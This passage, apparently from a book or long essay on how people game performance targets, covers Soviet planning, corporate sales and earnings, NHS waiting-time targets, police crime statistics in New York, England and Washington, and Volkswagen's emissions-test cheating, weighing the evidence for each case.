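Managers also had reasons to produce less than they could, because planners based new plans partly on past results. The arithmetic of this ratchet effect is simplest if a manager earns one rouble for each ton above the plan, and each year's plan equals the previous year's output. Call the first plan P and the output in three successive years y₁, y₂ and y₃. The three bonuses add up to:

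(y₁ − P) + (y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) = y₃ − P

Every ton produced in the first two years earns a rouble and then costs a rouble a year later, because it raises the next plan. Only the first plan and the final year's output affect the total. If the factory can produce 110 tons and the first plan is 100, the manager has these choices, among others:

| Output in each year | Bonus in each year | Total bonus | Total output |
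|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 330 |
| 100, 100, 110 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 310 |
| 110, 50, 110 (if a bonus cannot be negative) | 10, 0, 60 | 70 | 270 |

The first two rows pay the same, but in the second the factory produces 20 fewer tons. The third row shows that a manager who cannot lose money may do best by failing badly in one year and recovering in the next. The economist Martin Weitzman mentions this temptation in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) as one of the dangers of setting plans too high. In practice, repeated failure could end a career, so a manager was safer holding back a little every year. A manager who wanted his money early, or expected to change jobs before the third year, had reason to produce 110 tons immediately.

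Evidence that factories held back output is hard to find, because planners could not tell a factory that was working slowly from one at full capacity. False reports by Soviet managers offer a clue. A manager who lied could have claimed to beat the plan by a wide margin, which was generously rewarded. But in 16 cases of false accounting for which Harrison has the figure, the median claim was 100.9% of the plan. Managers who feared a higher target next time would be expected to claim this little, although a modest lie was also less likely to attract attention.

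### Paying for an honest forecast

Besides holding back output, a manager could argue for an easy plan before the year began. Abolishing targets would have removed both problems, but Weitzman points out that planners need to know in advance what each factory will deliver. If too few parts arrive, other factories stop, and unexpected extra parts are almost useless.

In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus scheme meant to draw honest forecasts from managers. Planners first gave a factory a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. The manager then replaced the target with his own forecast, which changed the planned bonus:

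planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (forecast − tentative target)

At the end of the period, the planners compared output with the forecast:

- if output was at or above the forecast, final bonus = planned bonus + α × (output − forecast)
- if output was below the forecast, final bonus = planned bonus − γ × (forecast − output)

The scheme works only if 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

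For example, take a tentative target of 100 tons and a tentative bonus of 1,000 roubles, with α = 6, β = 10 and γ = 14 roubles a ton. A manager who knows that his factory will produce exactly 110 tons faces these results:

| Forecast | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +60 | 1,060 |
| 110 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 120 | 1,200 | −140 | 1,060 |

The manager earns the most by forecasting the 110 tons he expects to produce. Below 110, each ton he adds to his forecast earns him 10 roubles (β) but loses him the 6 (α) he would have received for producing that ton above his forecast. Above 110, each added ton earns him 10 roubles but brings a penalty of 14 (γ) for falling short. If α were larger than β, he would forecast too little, and if γ were smaller than β, he would forecast as much as the planners let him.

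Usually a manager does not know exactly what his factory will produce. Let p be the probability that output reaches his forecast. One more ton in the forecast gains him β − α if the factory produces it and loses him γ − β if it does not, so he should raise his forecast until the two balance:

p × (β − α) = (1 − p) × (γ − β), which gives p = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

With the rates above, p is 4/8, so he picks a forecast that he has an even chance of meeting. If the planners raise γ to 26, p becomes 16/20, and he picks a lower one that he has a four-in-five chance of meeting. A manager who dislikes risk will forecast lower still. Planners can therefore choose how dependable forecasts are. Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a promised ton, α to the value of an unexpected ton, and γ to the damage from a missing ton. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed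 how to set the rates.

A manager earns the most under this scheme by forecasting honestly, a property that economists call incentive compatibility, but only if he ignores the future. If a high forecast this year means a higher tentative target next year, he again has a reason to understate. To prevent this, the Soviet rules fixed targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought that this made the ratchet effect much weaker without removing it, and he noted that the authorities had tinkered with earlier schemes. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse what happens when planners do adjust the next target. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice for this reason. That is plausible, but lecture slides are weak evidence for how thousands of factories behaved.

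Companies face the same difficulty. Chen observes that a salesperson whose forecast will become her quota has an incentive to forecast as low as possible. Weitzman thought the Soviet scheme might also help governments that hire contractors. A contractor that bears a larger share of any cost overrun than it keeps of any saving will exaggerate its initial estimate.

### Output that did not exist

Soviet managers who could not meet the plan could invent the missing output, a practice common enough to have its own word, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied 88 cases that Communist Party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962 and summaries of 59 trials held in 1946 and 1947. Where he could compare the fraud with the plan, it averaged 22% of the plan in the party's cases and 25% in the trials.

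Some managers counted the next month's output toward the current month's plan. A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan, which it actually completed on 15 September. It then reported meeting 100.3% of its September plan, which it completed on 15 October. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to catch up quietly. The scheme was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national contest, and workers who knew they had not earned it began to complain.

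Others counted the same goods twice. In December 1958 a rural district north of Moscow was going to miss its plan for dairy products, so officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and buy butter and other products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own. The farms lost money on every kilo because the shops charged more than the state paid, and the purchases left less butter for townspeople.

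The largest scandal followed Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, made spectacular promises, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered animals in huge numbers, including horses. Provinces also counted the same meat more than once as it passed between them, and included deliveries that had not yet taken place. Larionov shot himself in September 1960, and the fraud became a public scandal in January 1961.

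The planners' ignorance only partly explains such fraud. Buyers noticed at once when goods failed to arrive, and local officials often knew too, but the officials' careers depended on reports of success. Even when the truth reached Moscow, punishment was usually light. Four out of five of the party's cases ended in nothing worse than a transfer to another post, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. The exception was a crackdown after the war, when courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants in four months and sentenced four to death.

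Harrison suggests that leaders tolerated false reports partly because experienced managers were scarce and the plans themselves could be wrong. He argues that Riazan would have done more harm by meeting its plan honestly, because killing even more animals would have left less meat for later years. If he is right, gaming limited the damage from a bad target, though lowering the target would have been better.

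The total amount of false accounting remains unclear. Nove proposed that managers cheat about equally every year, so that cheating would exaggerate the level of Soviet output but not its growth. Harrison's 88 cases over twenty years instead came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. But the sample is small, and it depends on which complaints reached Moscow and which of them the party chose to investigate.

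### Sales that move to meet a deadline

Missing a Soviet plan target by one point had such serious consequences that a small lie could be very valuable. In 1960 one Leningrad brewery bought malt worth 1.7 million roubles from another and then sold a similar quantity back, and both counted the sales. According to Harrison, this and another trick added only 1% to 2% to each brewery's quarterly figures, just enough to take both over 100% of plan.

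A sales quota is a threshold, like a school pass mark or a hospital waiting-time limit. Companies often set quotas by the quarter or financial year, so salespeople can gain by moving a sale a few days. Paul Oyer looked for this among American manufacturers in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998). Because companies end their financial years in different months, he could separate the effect of the year-end from that of seasons and holidays. Sales were higher at the end of a company's financial year and lower at the start of the next. The dip suggests that salespeople brought some of the extra sales forward, though they may also work harder before a deadline and rest after it.

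Salespeople can use discounts to bring sales forward. A saleswoman might earn a 5% commission on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 20% on anything above that. If she closes two $1 million deals in different quarters, she earns $100,000 in total. If she closes both in the same quarter, she earns $250,000. She can persuade the second customer to sign early by taking $200,000 off the price, and she will still earn $210,000. The discount reduces her commission by $40,000 and the company's revenue by $200,000.

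Ian Larkin found this behaviour at a large software company whose commission rates rose in a similar way and reset every quarter. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014) shows that salespeople accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them. Larkin's checks ruled out deliberate price discrimination by the company as the cause of the lower prices. He estimated that the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue, not counting any extra work that the commissions encouraged or any good salespeople they attracted.

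### Profits just above zero

Executives can move profits between periods, as they can sales. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, and they include estimates such as how much customers will fail to pay. In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985), Paul Healy examined bonus plans that paid nothing below a minimum profit and, in many cases, nothing extra above a cap. He found that accruals tended to lower reported profit when it was below the minimum or above the cap, and to raise it in between. An executive who has no chance of a bonus this year can record as many costs as possible now to improve next year's profit, much like the factory manager who fails badly in the second year.

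In *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (1995), Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan confirmed that managers reduced reported profits when their bonuses had reached the cap, but found no such reduction when profits were too low for any bonus. They concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his contrary result.

Companies try to avoid reporting a loss even without a bonus plan, because investors dislike losses. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev plotted companies' earnings and found surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

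This use of the bunching test has a serious weakness. To compare companies of different sizes, Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's profit by the value of its shares. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton, in *Earnings Management?* (2005), objected that investors value loss-making companies differently. Suppose one company earns 5 cents a share and its shares cost $10, while another loses 5 cents a share and its shares cost $2. Dividing by the share price gives a profit of 0.5% and a loss of 2.5%, so the loss no longer looks small. A gap can therefore appear just below zero even if nobody has manipulated anything. The raw figures for earnings per share showed no such gap. The plot alone is poor evidence of manipulation, and even weaker evidence of how common it is.

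John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. The survey recorded what executives said they would do and did not measure the losses, but they had little reason to invent such unflattering answers.

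Outright fraud also seems to be more common where pay depends heavily on results. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which accounting fraud had affected 6.6% of companies whose senior executives had no performance pay, 10.5% of those where it made up as much as half of pay, and 15.5% of those where it made up more. Companies that choose strong incentives may differ in other ways, so the pay may not be the cause.

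### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted customers to use more of its services, so it measured the number of products sold to each household and set a goal of eight. Managers tracked sales closely, and staff who missed their quotas could lose their jobs. Employees opened accounts and applied for cards in customers' names without their permission. Some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them appear to be in use.

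The *Los Angeles Times* reported on sales pressure at Wells Fargo in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the city and two federal regulators imposed penalties totalling $185 million. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over unauthorised accounts. Its consultants had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised, and in 2017 the bank raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. Only about 85,000 of the original 1.5 million deposit accounts had generated fees, worth some $2 million, so most of the accounts did almost nothing for the bank except raise its sales count.

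A 2017 report for Wells Fargo's independent directors blamed the bank's sales goals, and the senior managers who defended them, for employees opening accounts without customers' permission. Staff called the annual targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers had blamed the dismissals on dishonest individuals, although thousands of dismissals should have made them doubt the quotas. The bank dropped product sales goals for its branch staff in 2016.

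In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 its employees had provided millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretences. The settlement also covered the bank's statements to investors, which had presented its sales per household as evidence of success. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on the bank's growth in June 2025.

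## Targets for hospitals and police forces

Hospitals and police forces rarely have profits to judge them by, so a government that wants to reward the good ones has to measure something else. From the 1980s, many governments set targets. Christopher Hood named the wider movement New Public Management in *A Public Management for All Seasons?* (1991). Its supporters wanted public services split into smaller units that competed with each other, run by professional managers who were free to manage, and rewarded for results on explicit measures of performance. Hood thought these ideas suited people mainly worried about waste, but he was less sure they would keep officials honest or services running in a crisis.

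In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power studied the auditing that came with this movement. He argued that governments had given public bodies more freedom but did not trust them, so they demanded constant proof that all was well. Auditors cannot check every operation or arrest, so they mostly check whether an organisation has good systems for checking itself. Power thought this could go wrong in opposite ways. A hospital might set up an office that satisfies the auditors while its doctors carry on as before, or the doctors might rearrange their work around whatever auditors can see. He supported this mostly with examples and did not estimate how often either happens.

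In hospitals and police forces, the people judged by the figures usually also record them. When a Soviet factory reported goods it hadn't made, a customer went without them and might complain. A hospital clerk can record a wait of four hours and ten minutes as three hours and fifty-five without prompting such a complaint, because the patient never sees the entry.

### England's star ratings

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing a yearly star rating for each public health care organisation, or trust. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, with a few marked as "key". The system eventually covered about 600 trusts. Highly rated trusts earned more freedom from inspection, while managers of low-rated trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood called this "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

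Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In the first year that this target counted towards star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the sanctions probably caused the improvement.

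Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. Some plots of response times had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had moved calls from the following minute to within the target. Trusts also had some control over which calls counted. One classed fewer than 10% of its emergency calls as life-threatening and another more than 50%, a difference too large for illness alone to explain. There were also allegations that trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would bring more patients within eight minutes' reach but leave rural patients waiting longer.

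Emergency waits also peaked at the four-hour limit, though much less sharply. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in the hallway and call them beds.

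The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report was in care that had no target. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort. It can happen without any false entry, so an audit of the waiting times would have found nothing wrong.

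Nobody checked the figures systematically. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The reasons ranged from junior staff following mistaken procedures to what looked like deliberate manipulation. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of trusts gamed, but they admit the evidence came to light haphazardly. They suspect that ministers preferred not to look because awkward findings would have spoiled a success.

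Patient surveys provide a rough check on the waiting times hospitals report. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of surveyed patients said so, up from 69% two years earlier. People misjudge time, especially when they are ill, so the gap alone is weak evidence of misreporting. But if patients misjudge it to a similar degree each year, the rise from 69% to 77% means that waits did get shorter, though by less than the official figures implied.

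### Evidence that the targets worked

Long waits were more common in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Because a difference on one date could have older causes, Carol Propper and colleagues compared changes over time in England and Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010). Waiting times in England fell relative to those in Scotland after the new regime began. They also looked for the harm that multitask theory predicts, and found no sign that hospitals had cut back on work that was monitored less closely or sent patients home in worse health. Timothy Besley, Gwyn Bevan and Konrad Burchardi compared England with Wales in *Naming and Shaming* (2009) and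 also concluded that the English regime had reduced long waits. Bevan had helped to expose the gaming, so his agreement carries some weight. In an account of Bevan's research, the LSE, his university, quotes the health service historian Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked.

These results do not contradict the case of the eye patients, because an average over all hospitals can show no harm even though one hospital did serious damage, particularly if the patients it harmed came back years later or not at all. The comparisons do show fairly convincingly that gaming did not produce the whole improvement.

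Deaths are a better test of a waiting-time target than recorded waits, because falsifying the records does not save lives. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a share the government later lowered to 95%. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* reports that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Because admission counted toward the target, a doctor whose patient had waited three hours and fifty minutes could meet it by sending the patient to a ward, even if the patient didn't need one.

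*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses this bunching to estimate the rule's effects. The rule shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. These patients were 14% less likely to die, although doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, which looks like gaming.

The fall in deaths might have come from the extra admissions, a distortion caused by the target, rather than from shorter waits. Gruber and colleagues checked this by comparing groups of patients who differed in how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those with the largest rise in admissions. On VoxEU they cautioned that this comparison is not causal. The main result also depends on their estimate of what waits would have been without the target. Other evidence makes it plausible that long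 waits cause deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

The four-hour rule worked partly because it measured something close to what mattered. Even doctors who cared only about meeting the target had to move people out of a crowded emergency department, which was good for many patients. An eight-minute ambulance target may help in a similar way, but only if the ambulance actually arrives.

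### The secret lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals for military veterans. It aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days, and waiting times affected managers' appraisals and bonuses. In 2014 a retired doctor alleged that the hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, kept secret waiting lists and that up to 40 veterans had died while waiting.

The department measured waits from the date the patient wanted to be seen, which a clerk typed in. Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March and the first free appointment is on 10 June. The clerk asks whether 10 June would suit him and, when he agrees, enters it as the date he wanted. The computer then records a wait of zero days. Other requests were never entered in the system.

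The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs checked a sample of 226 veterans at the department's Phoenix health care system. Phoenix had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, with 43% of patients waiting more than 14 days. The inspector general found an average of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than 14. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned at the end of May 2014.

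In the final report, the inspector general identified 28 patients who had suffered clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclusively say that delays had caused any deaths. A nationwide audit found that 13% of schedulers had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. The auditors concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable because too many veterans needed care and there were too few appointments. England's health service had rapidly growing budgets when it cut its waits, but Phoenix had far more patients than it could see. A clerk under pressure there could do little to meet the target except change the date.

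### League tables return

England abolished star ratings in the mid-2000s and last met the four-hour standard nationally in 2015. On 9 September 2025, NHS England ranked all 205 trusts in separate league tables for acute hospitals, ambulance trusts, and mental health and community trusts. Waiting times counted heavily, and a trust in financial deficit could not reach the top two of four bands, however good its care. The government promised the best trusts more freedom and warned that managers who failed persistently could lose pay.

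Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London, came first among acute hospitals, and the general hospital in King's Lynn came last. Specialist hospitals dominated the top of the table, which may reflect the kind of patients they treat as much as how well they are run. Health researchers objected that a single rank hides differences between departments, as they had with the star ratings. Bevan and Hood had pointed out that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor service, and they cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care.

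A quarrel about waiting lists ran alongside. Each month the list for planned treatment changes by a simple sum:

new list = old list + patients who join − patients treated − patients removed for other reasons

A hospital can shorten its waiting list by deleting entries, even if it treats fewer patients than join. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting. If 100 more join in a month, the hospital treats 90 and staff delete 30 entries, the list falls to 980. Hospitals call the deletions "validation". Many are proper, because the patient has died, recovered or paid for private treatment, or is listed twice. But staff may also delete people who still need an operation and missed a letter asking them to confirm it.

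In 2025 NHS England paid trusts extra to validate their waiting lists, reportedly £33 for each removal above an expected number. Ministers presented the shrinking list as a sign of recovery, while researchers at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out that unreported removals accounted for much of the change. Validation is worth paying for because hospitals need accurate lists to plan. But the payment rises with the number of people removed, whether or not they still need treatment, much like the exclusions that raised family doctors' scores. Telephoning a random sample of those removed would help estimate how many removals were mistakes.

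### CompStat

The New York Police Department started CompStat in 1994 under its commissioner, William Bratton, and his deputy Jack Maple. Each precinct sent in its crime figures every week, and a central unit compared them with earlier periods and mapped where crimes clustered. Senior officers then called precinct commanders to headquarters, showed them the maps and questioned them about what was happening in each cluster and what they would do about it. At a later meeting the senior officers checked whether the commanders had done it and whether crime had fallen. Commanders who kept giving poor answers could lose their posts.

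*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) lists the system's four principles as accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders to account. Holding commanders to account can make the information less accurate, because it comes from their own precincts.

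A precinct can improve its figures without altering its records of the most serious crimes. In New York, stealing goods worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, one of the felonies that CompStat counts. Stealing anything cheaper is usually a misdemeanour, which CompStat does not count. If a victim says that a stolen laptop cost $1,100, an officer can look up a second-hand price of $800 and record that instead, which may even be a fair valuation. He can also visit the victim and ask so many sceptical questions that she withdraws her complaint.

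In 2008, John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York officers of the rank of captain and above. Of the 491 who replied, more than 100 said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports, and some described tricks like these. Retired officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the survey could not measure how many reports police changed. But officers who had worked under CompStat recalled more pressure to reduce crime, and less insistence on accurate figures, than those who retired before it. General resentment of the department does not easily explain that difference.

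CompStat's defenders reply that crime in New York really did fall. Franklin Zimring tested this in *The City That Became Safe* (2012) using health officials' counts of homicide victims from death certificates and drivers' reports of stolen cars to their insurers, neither of which the police control. Both sources confirmed the police figures, which showed homicide down by more than 80% and car theft by more than 90% between 1990 and 2009, falls too large to produce by reclassifying reports.

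Zimring's checks work best for the crimes that are hardest to hide. A sergeant cannot record a murder as a misdemeanour, but he has a good deal of discretion over how to classify a fight or a stolen purse. After whistleblowers complained, the department commissioned an outside review, whose members concluded in 2013 that misclassification might have had an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates. It is quite possible that crime fell enormously and that the police exaggerated the fall in a few categories. It is unclear whether CompStat deserves the credit, since New York's decline began before 1994 and many cities without the system also became safer.

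### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

England and Wales can check police crime figures better than most countries can, because an annual national survey asks thousands of people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. According to the Office for National Statistics, police figures for comparable offences fell by 33% between 2006–07 and 2011–12, while the survey's figures fell by 17%. Either victims had become less willing to go to the police, or the police were recording a smaller share of the crimes reported to them.

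In January 2014 the country's statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from police figures, after a serving constable told a parliamentary committee that officers routinely downgraded offences. That November the police inspectorate published *Crime-Recording: Making the Victim Count*. Inspectors had compared thousands of reports from the public with what forces recorded, and estimated that the police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, about 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Forces had also wrongly cancelled many crime records, including more than 200 for rape.

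Not all of this was gaming. The inspectors blamed heavy workloads, poor supervision and officers who did not know the rules, as well as pressure from targets. Even without a target, an officer who believes a complaint will go nowhere can save an hour by not recording it. But careless errors should sometimes inflate the count, and these errors overwhelmingly reduced it. Forces later improved, and by about 2021 they were recording more than 92% of reported crimes. Recorded crime had risen sharply in the meantime, though the survey showed no comparable rise.

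### Washington under Nixon

Richard Nixon campaigned in 1968 against crime in Washington, where the federal government had direct power. Jerry Wilson, who became police chief in 1969, made clear that he would replace district commanders who could not bring crime down. The reported crime rate then fell.

In *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), David Seidman and Michael Couzens examined the fall in reported crime. The FBI's index of serious crime then included a theft only if the goods were worth at least $50, so an officer could keep a theft out of the index by valuing the goods at $49. After Wilson took over, police valued a larger share of thefts at under $50, although rising prices should have pushed more of them above that threshold. Seidman and Couzens also found signs that officers had recorded burglaries as lesser offences. They attributed part of the decline to such downgrading.

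### Washington under Trump

In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, took control of its police for 30 days and sent in federal officers and the National Guard. City officials replied that crime was already falling, and cited police figures. Nixon's administration had stood to gain from low crime figures, but Trump's had an interest in showing that the city's figures were too low, and Republican investigators were soon looking for evidence that they were.

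*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the Republican majority of the House Oversight Committee, draws on interviews with eight current and suspended police commanders. It accuses the chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing them to keep crimes out of the daily public report, which covers only nine kinds of felony. Commanders had to tell their superiors about such a crime before anyone classified it, and they expected Smith to humiliate them in briefings if numbers rose. One described a shooting in which nobody was hit. He reported it as assault with a dangerous weapon, which counts in the public figures, but an executive assistant chief sent word that it was "endangerment with a firearm", which does not count.

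Five days later, House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) quoted the same commanders to support the opposite conclusion. All of them said that crime was well below its 2023 peak, and several denied any pressure to downgrade offences. One said that if he hid crimes, the chief would send his officers to another district. That gives commanders a reason to report honestly, though it competes with the fear of losing their jobs. The Democrats complained that the majority had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not judge which side had quoted more fairly.

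Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for Washington, reviewed police reports separately. According to the Associated Press, her office found that police had misclassified a significant number of them in ways that made crime look lower, but it found no grounds for criminal charges. Smith, who had by then stepped down, denied that anyone had manipulated the statistics on her watch. Mayor Muriel Bowser thought the federal reports lacked sufficient evidence and context. The Democrats also cited a leaked draft of the prosecutor's memorandum, which listed only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. If the final version agreed, the prosecutor's review did not show that the majority's main example was a widespread practice, although the draft did identify ten aggravated assaults that belonged in the more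 serious category.

Homicide counts suggest that much of the decline was real. Washington had 274 homicides in 2023 and 187 in 2024, before any federal operation, and 127 in 2025. As in New York, these counts don't show whether the police also understated assaults.

Bowser asked the city's inspector general to investigate. His office reported on 28 July 2026 that police controls over crime data had undergone a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" between 2015 and 2025. Until about 2013, a review unit outside the patrol hierarchy had compared each classification with the officer's description of the crime. The unit could send reports back and made the final decision in disputes. The department disbanded it and never replaced it, which left supervisors to check the figures used to evaluate their own districts.

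The computer system made the problem worse. Authorised users could change the classification of an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but no one routinely read the logs. In a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected, 66 had missing or inadequate descriptions or lacked other required information, yet the software had let officers submit them. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

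The Associated Press noted that the report did not indicate fraud or intent. The inspector general had not set out to look for either, and did not test whether particular crimes were correctly classified or whether past figures were reliable. The office audited the system of control rather than the numbers, which is the kind of audit Power describes. Some staff told the office that supervisors had influenced classifications to get the crime trends they wanted. Because the controls failed, someone could easily have altered the figures, but the audit did not measure how often this happened.

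Other inquiries looked more closely at individual conduct. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation*, the committee's chairman said that the department's internal affairs division had substantiated claims involving police leaders. In May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, put 13 officers on leave, and NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that the investigation led to the proposed firing of 13 top officials. None of these inquiries had produced a public estimate of how inaccurate the crime figures were.

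Seidman and Couzens could detect downgrading from the outside because police recorded a dollar value for every theft. Assaults have no such value, but the city also has a log of emergency calls, which is kept by an office separate from the police. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one case number, believing they concerned one event. They were three burglaries, and the error came to light only because the dispatcher asked for clarification. The inspector general recommended that the department's new review staff compare calls with crime reports. The police accepted the inspector general's other proposals but not this one, arguing that operators do not classify calls under the criminal code and that their first impressions often change. The inspector general answered that the purpose was to find missing incidents, and asked the department to reconsider.

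## Emissions tests, audits and credit ratings

Police forces and hospitals that record their own results can alter them. An outsider can do the measuring instead, but the figures may be no better if the examined party knows when the measuring happens or chooses and pays the outsider. Volkswagen exploited the first weakness, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and banks selling mortgage securities exploited the second.

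### Volkswagen

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. To get one, it reports the results of laboratory tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that every model gets the same test, but anyone who knows the schedule can write software to detect it.

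In its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department, signed in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted to cheating on American diesel emissions tests. Strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, took full effect with 2007 models. Managers realised they could not build a diesel that met the limits and that Americans would want to buy. Engineers therefore wrote software that detected tests by comparing the car's movement with the test schedules. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. In larger models, it also saved a urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the cars needed a smaller tank and had more luggage space.

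Some engineers objected in 2006, and a manager told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Around 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system more than it could withstand for long. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

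The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on real roads. By March 2014 the university had found that two of the three cars it tested, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The road measurements worked as an audit because the Volkswagens' software had no test schedule to recognise.

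But they did not reveal why the figures differed, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults. California's air regulator kept testing and asked increasingly specific questions, and American regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californians that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. By then the company had sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and according to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Volkswagen*, a court imposed a further $2.8 billion criminal penalty in April 2017.

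### Passing a fuel test legally

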